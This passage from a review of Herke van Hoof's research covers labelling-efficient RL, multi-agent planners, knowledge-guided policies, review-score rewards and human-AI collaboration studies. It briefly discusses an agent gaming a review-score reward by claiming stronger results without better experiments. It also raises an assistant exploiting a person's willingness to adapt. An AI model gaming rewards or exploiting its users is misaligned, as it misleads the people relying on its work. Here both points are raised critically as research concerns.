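| Starting labels + TriDet | 26.1% | 1.39 |
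| Starting labels + random segments | 5.3% | 1.17 |

The paper reports that Play Segmentation did better than a policy with twice as many labels in both environments. The CALVIN result is less certain, because the lead over the policy with 50% of the labels (1.48 against 1.41) is smaller than the standard deviation across the four training runs.

The abstract of Höpner's thesis, *Algorithms for knowledge-guided sequential decision-making* (2026), gives a larger figure, "performance comparable to five times the labeled data". The paper's results don't support this figure and better support "twice". In BabyAI, the policy trained with 50% of the labels, five times the starting amount, solved 80.5% of tasks, compared with 70.2% for Play Segmentation. Linear interpolation between the results for 25% and 50% puts Play Segmentation level with about 34% of the labels, or 3.4 times the starting amount.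 The same calculation for CALVIN gives about 2.5 times. Only the correctly cut segments beat five times the labels in BabyAI, and those relied on boundaries that were already known. Höpner doesn't name an experiment in the abstract, so the larger figure may come from a later result or from a loose reading of this one.

Bad cuts account for much of the remaining gap. The labelling network was about 92% accurate on correctly cut BabyAI segments, but only 52% of the labels on Play Segmentation's segments matched the record. The true figure is somewhat higher, because an agent can complete a second instruction on its way to the first. About 83% of Play Segmentation's cuts were in the right place, but it found only 63% of the boundaries, so some of its segments contained two or more instructions. UnLoc and TriDet placed only 28% and 34% of their cuts correctly. They need a window that holds one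 whole instruction, which is hard to choose in BabyAI because some instructions take a few steps and others take many. Both methods helped in CALVIN, where all instructions take 32–64 steps.

In CALVIN, Play Segmentation also found many more examples of some tasks than of others, and the policy improved most on the tasks with the most new examples. Nobody can measure how well the method cut the CALVIN recordings, because they aren't fully labelled. A developer using the method on real recordings would have the same problem.

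The experiments measured the number of labels, not the hours spent on them. Play Segmentation needs people to mark exactly where each labelled instruction starts and ends, which probably takes longer than just naming the instruction. People also have to produce the recordings. In BabyAI the method saved no human effort, because a bot did everything.

### Pooling demonstrations from different agents

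Another way to reduce the number of demonstrations needed for each robot is to share them between robots. But robots move differently, so a demonstration by one may include actions that another can't perform. Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) addressed this in *Making Universal Policies Universal* by separating what should happen from how a particular agent makes it happen.

Their planner is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plan remains. Given an instruction and the current view of the gridworld, it generates the next three views. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, takes each pair of consecutive views and predicts the action that leads from the first to the second. All the agents share the planner, but each has its own inverse dynamics model, which needs little data.

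The planner still needs information about what an agent can do, or it may plan a diagonal step for an agent that can only move straight ahead. The researchers tried giving it an ID for each agent, a list of the agent's possible actions, or an example video of each action. They trained it on pooled demonstrations from six types of agent in BabyAI and held out two more types for testing. The table shows the share of tasks solved in a room with three distractors.

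| Method | Six training agents | Two unseen agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate planner, agent's own small dataset | 62.7% | 65.0% |
| Shared planner, no information about the agent | 72.6% | 31.5% |
| Shared planner, list of actions | 89.2% | 54.1% |
| Shared planner, then fine-tuned on the agent's own data | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Shared imitation policy, separate output for each agent | 80.1% | 1.6% |
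| The same imitation policy, then fine-tuned | 81.1% | 74.2% |
| Separate imitation policy, agent's own large dataset | 95.3% | 94.4% |

The large dataset in the last row contains as many demonstrations as the whole pool. Sharing therefore gave each agent much of the benefit of a large dataset while it contributed only a small part of the data. The paper's headline improvement of 42.20% matches the relative rise from 62.7% to 89.2%, a gain of 26.5 percentage points. The shared planner did not always outperform imitation learning. In a simpler room with a single object, an imitation policy that chose from the combined actions of all the agents solved 88.0% of tasks after fine-tuning, compared with 85.0% for the shared planner with the list of actions.

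The planner failed on unseen agents. Even with a list of their actions, it did worse than a planner trained only on the new agent's small dataset. Fine-tuning helped, and so did two other changes. When the researchers drew the same amount of data from 6,595 types of agent instead of six, success on unseen agents rose from 54.1% to 90.6% with the list of actions, and from 40.4% to 61.1% with example videos. Planning two steps ahead and letting each agent find its own way to that point raised success to 91.8%, even though the planner had no information about the unseen agents. However, each agent then needed a policy for reaching nearby goals, which takes more data to train than an inverse dynamics model.

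The method also requires much more computation. Training took about 40 times as many updates as imitation learning, and each plan took 128 runs of the network instead of one. The results suggest that people could provide fewer demonstrations for each robot, but don't measure how much human effort this would save, because a bot supplied the demonstrations here too.

### Comparison with large demonstration sets

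Many robotics researchers address the shortage of demonstrations by building larger datasets. Höpner and colleagues cite Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many kinds of robot arm, and RT-2, which adapts large vision-language models using robot data. Other researchers generate more demonstrations. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), the simulated robot policies learn from human demonstrations mixed with trajectories from MimicGen, a program that produces variations on human demonstrations. Like Höpner's shared planner, this work uses a learned inverse dynamics model to extract actions.

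Höpner's experiments can't show whether his methods would save as much labelling for policies like these. He tested them on much smaller policies, and even with every label the CALVIN policy completed only 1.7 of five instructions on average. A policy built on a large pretrained model might need fewer labelled demonstrations, so there would be less labelling to save. But a method that learns from unlabelled recordings becomes more useful as more recordings become available.

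Many tutorial videos already show how to use the ordinary software that computer-use agents operate. The pipeline in *T2T Technical Report* (2026) turns these videos into training data for the agents. It uses the screen recording and transcript to infer when the user acts, what kind of action they take and where on the screen they aim it, then groups the actions into tasks. This is harder than the problem in Play Segmentation, where the robot recordings include the actions. T2T also stores how it reached each decision so that developers can filter out unreliable data later.

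### Using knowledge that people have already recorded

Some of what an agent needs to know is already in databases such as WordNet, a dictionary-like resource which records that an apple is a fruit and a fruit is a food. In *Leveraging class abstraction for commonsense reinforcement learning via residual policy gradient methods* (2022), Höpner, Tiddi and van Hoof used these classes to guide an RL agent. If the agent learns that fruit belongs in the fridge, it can put away a pear it has never seen before.

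The method describes each situation at several levels, from specific objects to very general classes. A separate network at each level scores the possible actions, and the policy adds up the scores. If the scores are simply added, the agent may memorise what to do with each object and ignore the classes, so the researchers train each level to do as well as possible using only its own scores and those of the more general levels. This makes the general levels learn what they can without help from the specific ones, which learn the exceptions.

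They tested this in a text game in which the agent tidies a house and earns a reward for each object it puts in the right place. The agent with classes was at most 20 training episodes ahead of one without them, out of 100. With objects it had not seen in training, it earned 0.94 of the maximum reward, compared with 0.85 without classes. Classes defined by hand gave 0.96, so WordNet replaced that manual work with little loss of reward. Otherwise the method reduced the experience the agent needed but not human effort, since the game supplied the reward.

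The method depends on the quality of the database. Classes from two other databases, DBpedia and ConceptNet, made learning worse. With DBpedia, the program matched many objects to the wrong entries and so grouped unrelated things together. ConceptNet often lists several classes for one object, and averaging them gave similar objects different representations. In a second game, where the agent combines ingredients to make new objects, word embeddings (numerical representations of words learned from text) generalised better than WordNet's classes.

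### Peer reviews as a reward

Höpner's thesis, for which the University of Amsterdam lists van Hoof as a supervisor, also considers agents that do scientific research. These agents need a reward for good work, but expert reviews are slow and expensive. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could predict review scores and citations instead, in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, a related paper that van Hoof did not co-author. They collected 34,646 submissions, mostly to machine learning conferences, with 128,602 existing human reviews.

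Their model scores a paper from its title and abstract. They trained one version on pairs of papers with the Bradley-Terry model, as in RLHF, but took the comparisons from existing reviews or citation counts.

Across all the conferences, the model picked the more-cited paper of a pair 60.8% of the time, slightly better than chance, but it did no better than guessing at picking the better-reviewed paper. When the researchers trained it on a single conference, it picked the better-reviewed paper 58–59% of the time. In a test on 200 papers from one conference, its scores correlated at 0.33 with the average human score. A single human reviewer reached 0.41 with the other reviewers, and an automated reviewer based on a large language model reached 0.16. The language-model reviewers in these comparisons date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

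A more basic objection is that neither score may measure scientific quality. Among 15,002 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was only 0.19. The correlation may be weak partly because the sample leaves out rejected papers, but the two scores clearly don't measure the same thing. Hoepner and colleagues call both "imperfect proxies", since citations also depend on how well known the authors are, and reviews on who happens to review the paper.

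The problem would get worse if an agent trained on these scores. Hoepner and colleagues found that phrases claiming strong results, such as a speed-up over existing systems, raised the predicted scores. The model's only input is the title and abstract, so an agent could earn more reward by claiming better results without running a better experiment. Adding the rest of the paper barely improved citation predictions, so it would not obviously prevent this. The researchers did not test the scores as a reward for training an agent.

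Later work has used such scores to train models that review papers, not agents that write them. *ProReviewer* (2026) rewards a model partly for giving scores close to those of human reviewers. *ReviewGuard* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward based on citations and reports that this predicts a paper's long-term impact better than imitating human reviewers does, though it acknowledges that citations are a noisy measure of scientific value. The better predictions show only that a model can learn what gets cited. Testing whether highly cited work is also good would require comparing the scores with careful expert judgements, which take the human effort that an automatic reward is supposed to save.

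## Agents that assist and work with people

The people who label recordings or give demonstrations usually finish before the agent starts its job. Van Hoof has also worked on agents that deal with people while they work. This is part of hybrid intelligence, which Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, define as the combination of human and machine intelligence to extend people's abilities instead of replacing them, and to reach goals that neither could reach alone. Van Hoof is one of the paper's 26 authors, who set out four aims:

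- Collaborative: systems should work well in a team with people, which requires some understanding of what their human colleagues believe and want.
- Adaptive: they should learn from people and adjust to them and to their surroundings.
- Responsible: they should behave ethically and respect legal limits.
- Explainable: people and systems should be able to explain their goals and strategies to each other.

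Learning with people comes mostly under the adaptive aim. Akata and colleagues argue that developers can't settle in advance everything an agent needs to know, because tasks, team members and preferences change after deployment. They ask how an agent can communicate its intentions, request and use complex feedback, and follow a change in someone's preferences without relearning everything. One existing approach is to learn a separate reward function for each thing the user cares about, such as cost and travel time, so that only the weights on these functions have to change when the user's preferences do. But an agent that keeps learning is harder to keep safe, and its decisions are harder to trace.

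The Hybrid Intelligence Centre pursues this agenda at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU) and six other Dutch universities. Its projects range from lifestyle advice for people with diabetes to microsurgery, according to VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?* Besides co-writing the agenda, van Hoof has co-supervised doctoral research at the Centre.

A person can be an agent's teacher, user or partner. A teacher supplies evidence about the task, such as comparisons or demonstrations. A user is meant to benefit from what the agent does, although the agent may also learn from the user's behaviour. A partner also acts, and adapts to the agent, so the agent has to learn about behaviour that its own actions keep changing.

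### Timing exercise reminders

*Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* (Wang, Sporrel and colleagues, 2021), which van Hoof co-authored, uses RL to find better moments to remind people to go for a run, since a reminder is little use during a meeting. Every hour between 8:00 and 20:00, the app decides whether to send a reminder, up to 14 a week. It bases this decision on the time, the user's calendar, how many reminders remain that week, and how long ago the user last ran or received a reminder. The reward is 1 if the user exercises within the hour and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to rate the reminders.

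An untrained agent would annoy people with badly timed reminders while it learned, so the researchers first trained the policy in simulation, using records of about 440,000 runs by more than 10,000 people.

Eleven people enrolled in the study, and seven completed all four weeks. They used the app without these reminders for three weeks and received 79 of them in the fourth. They clicked on 18 (23%), and reacted to about 15 (19%) within 50 minutes. The abstract reports the latter figure as 83.3% of reminders, but that is a share of the 18 clicked.

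The seven participants exercised six times in total in the fourth week, compared with an average of 4.7 times a week before that. Four of the six sessions came within five hours after a reminder, which could easily be a coincidence. Each person received about 11 reminders, and the five-hour periods after them add up to as much as 56 of the week's 84 decision hours. A session at a random time could therefore have up to a 67% chance of falling within one of those periods, the same share as the four out of six in the study.

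This feasibility study showed that the app could run on people's own phones without making them stop using it. Four of the seven participants said they rarely or never felt annoyed, though three thought the reminders came at the wrong times. The study can't show that RL picked better moments, because nobody received reminders at random or fixed times for comparison. It also didn't test learning from individual users, because one week was too short for that, so the app kept using the policy from the simulation.

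Better-timed reminders may not be enough to make people exercise more. *The Design and Development of a Personalized Leisure Time Physical Activity Application* cites an earlier study in which people found well-timed reminders more useful than randomly timed ones but did not necessarily become more active.

### Leaving people room to move

A robot that crosses a busy hall should avoid getting in people's way, but politeness is hard to write down as a reward function. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) rewarded a robot for preserving the empowerment of the people around it. Empowerment measures how much someone's choice of action can affect what happens next:

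ε(z) = max over ω of I(z′; u | z) = max over ω of [H(u | z) − H(u | z, z′)]

Here z is the person's current situation, u is their action, z′ is the situation that follows, and ω is a rule for choosing actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much the outcome reveals about the action. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first entropy is high if the person might do many different things. The second is high if several actions lead to the same outcome, so that choosing between them makes no difference.

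Suppose a person can step in four directions, each leading to a different place. Their empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a robot blocks two of the directions, trying either one leaves the person where they are. There are then three possible outcomes, so empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If obstacles block all four directions, empowerment is zero.

Neural networks estimate a lower bound on empowerment from a map of each person's surroundings. This estimate has a weight of 0.75 in the reward. The remaining 0.25 goes to a task reward for reaching the robot's goal without hitting anyone or coming too close. People don't have to label polite behaviour or tell the robot where they are going. The idea resembles preserving option value under reward uncertainty, except that the robot protects people's options rather than its own.

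Van der Heiden and colleagues first tested the robot among five simulated pedestrians and compared it with SARL, an RL method that rewards only safe and successful navigation. The pedestrians took an average of 9.1 seconds to reach their goals around the empowerment robot and 10.7 seconds around the SARL robot. They also took 9.1 seconds when the simulator made a robot invisible to them, which suggests that the empowerment robot hardly delayed them. The empowerment robot itself took slightly longer than the SARL robot, 10.9 seconds against 10.6.

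In a further test, thirty people each steered one pedestrian in a simulator, crossed the robot's path and rated its social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot got the highest ratings, and the paper reports a statistically significant difference between the three robots. The analysis is in some doubt because the paper describes every participant rating all three robots, but its degrees of freedom (2 and 27) fit three separate groups of ten.

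Empowerment also measures what people can do rather than what they want. Someone waiting for a robot to hand them a cup wants the robot to come close, even though it will then block some of their movements. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) cites this work along with a later method that encourages variety in pedestrians' actions. That method has a similar aim and could have the same weakness.

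### Giving a partner time to adapt

When two agents learn at the same time, each has to learn about another agent whose behavior keeps changing. Loftin, Çelikok, van Hoof and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for agents that know only their own payoffs, in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*. One agent, the leader, chooses a strategy first, and the other, the follower, chooses its best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the strategy that gives it the highest payoff after the follower responds.

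Their example is a game between two producers of the same good. The leader makes x units and the follower makes y, and the price falls as the total rises. After costs, the leader earns x(49 − x − y) and the follower earns y(49 − x − y). The follower's best response is y = (49 − x)/2. If each producer adjusts to the other's current output, both end up at 16.33 units. The table shows what happens if the leader then increases its output.

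| Situation | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both adjust to each other | 16.33 | 16.33 | 267 | 267 |
| Leader moves to 20 | 20 | 16.33 | 253 | 207 |
| Follower has responded | 20 | 14.5 | 290 | 210 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | 24.5 | 12.25 | 300 | 150 |

Moving to 20 at first lowers the leader's payoff from 267 to 253. If the leader goes back immediately, it never finds out that the follower would have cut its output, so it has to hold its strategy fixed long enough to see the response. The follower in the paper's experiment closes a fifth of the remaining gap in each round, so it has made 89% of its adjustment after ten rounds.

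Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, Hi-C (hierarchical learning with commitments), turns this into a learning rule. The leader makes a small random change to its strategy, holds the changed strategy for k rounds and then updates:

new x = x + α · f₁(x + δΔ, ỹ) / (δΔ)

The random direction Δ is +1 or −1, δ is the size of the change, ỹ is the follower's latest response, f₁ is the leader's payoff and α is the learning rate. If a strategy has several parts, each part gets its own random direction. Each trial moves x in the direction tried, in proportion to the payoff, so on average x moves in the better direction. Earlier methods calculated the direction from the follower's payoff function, which a leader wouldn't know when working with a stranger.

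The paper proves that the leader's strategy converges to a point where the slope of its payoff is zero, taking the follower's response into account. Under stricter conditions, this point is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof requires the follower to have one stable best response to each leader strategy, and to approach it quickly enough that its remaining error shrinks faster than the leader's trial changes, which get smaller over time. If the follower steadily climbs towards a single, sharply defined peak in its payoff, it is enough for k to grow with the logarithm of the number of updates.

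In 32 runs of the producer game, Hi-C converged to the equilibrium with another learning program as the follower. Loftin and colleagues want to understand collaboration with people as well as between programs, but people don't fit the assumptions well. A person may respond differently to the same strategy on different days, or may try to lead. A person would also have to respond 10,000 times over 1,000 updates of ten rounds each.

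A person might not benefit from following. In the producer game, the leader gains 33 by leading and the follower loses 117, so together they earn less than before. An assistant that maximised its own payoff this way could take advantage of a person's willingness to adapt. This conflict disappears if both have the same payoff, but Loftin and colleagues point out that the leader–follower arrangement is then unnecessary. They also describe a way for two agents to learn who should lead by trying both roles, though they can't guarantee that the agents will settle on fixed roles.

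### Operators of critical networks

Van Hoof's current work with human operators is part of AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic. He co-authored a perspective article on the project's approach, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025). The article draws on a joint workshop with network operators such as TenneT and Deutsche Bahn, and contains no experiment.

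When a power line is about to overload, engineers now look for a remedy largely by hand and check it in a simulator. Mussi and colleagues propose an assistant that recommends actions and learns from the operator's feedback. It would have to leave enough time to carry out the remedy before the deadline. If the line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the remedy takes ten, the operator has five minutes to choose it, including any time spent answering the assistant's questions.

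The long-term aim is co-learning, in which the operator learns what the assistant can and can't do while the assistant adapts to the operator. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real examples are scarce. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a grid tool that recommends remedies but leaves the operator in full control. Operators could also enter their own remedies and compare them with the tool's. The paper lists co-learning among the methods researchers still have to develop.

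In *Sebastiaan de Peuter to join our team as postdoc* (2025), van Hoof announced that de Peuter would study the interaction between learning agents and human operators for the project. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), a paper on assistants for people with limited time and mental capacity, cites de Peuter's earlier work on inferring people's preferences using a realistic model of how they choose. As of April 2026, van Hoof's University of Amsterdam publication list included no paper with de Peuter. A later publication connected with the project, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), concerns controlling the power grid in the AI4REALNET benchmark rather than helping an operator.

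### Doctoral projects and a graduate course

Two doctoral projects at the Hybrid Intelligence Centre are again about people as teachers. In *Open PhD position on interactive robot learning at VU* (2025), van Hoof advertised a project on robots that learn from "flexible human input", with Kim Baraka as main supervisor and himself as co-supervisor. The other project concerns brain signals as implicit feedback, which people give without deciding to. As of April 2026, van Hoof's publication list included no results from either project.

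Brain signals could save people the effort of pressing a button or explaining what went wrong. But people would have to wear sensors, and researchers would have to work out whether a signal meant disapproval of the agent or just surprise. Mussi and colleagues suggest that an assistant could also use physiological measurements to estimate an operator's stress and mental workload, and adjust how much information it shows.

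To give useful feedback, teachers also need to understand what an agent has learned. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), with funding from the Hybrid Intelligence project, examined what people infer about an RL agent's learning from watching it.

Van Hoof co-organises a graduate course on RL agents that assist or collaborate with people, which he announced in *2-day graduate course on “adaptive hybrid intelligence”* (2023). TU Delft's *SIKS course on Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Hybrid Intelligence* advertised a two-day course for October 2025 on topics including RLHF and GRPO.

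### The cost in attention

An agent that learns while people use it may need fewer labels in advance, but it can take up their attention instead. In the exercise study, only four sessions followed a reminder within five hours, about one for every 20 reminders, and the reminders may not have caused all four. One participant told Wang and colleagues that reminders at impossible times felt "like giving up" and might eventually make people delete the app. The agent's reward didn't account for this burden, and only the weekly limit kept the number of interruptions down.

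Asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mussi and colleagues note that people who passively supervise an automated system quickly become less vigilant and more tired, and lose skills they no longer use. They suggest making the operator a "director" who gives instructions to AI agents and stays involved in decisions. This might make better use of the operator's attention but would not free them for other tasks. Mussi and colleagues also say there is little evidence on whether making an AI system more transparent reduces workload or improves response times.

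A question is worth asking if the trouble it prevents outweighs the interruption. If an operator needs 30 minutes to correct a wrong action and two minutes to answer a question, asking saves time only when more than one in 15 questions prevents an error. This calculation leaves out the effort of returning to the interrupted task and the burden of staying available. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) addresses the choice of whether to ask when users have limited attention.

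The most encouraging evidence comes from *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a paper from outside van Hoof's group in which a robot exploring an area learned when asking for human help was worth the interruption. In simulation and in studies with real users, the robot explored better while issuing fewer alerts, and its operators had less work. Neither the exercise app's reward nor the empowerment robot's reward accounts for whether help is worth the interruption.
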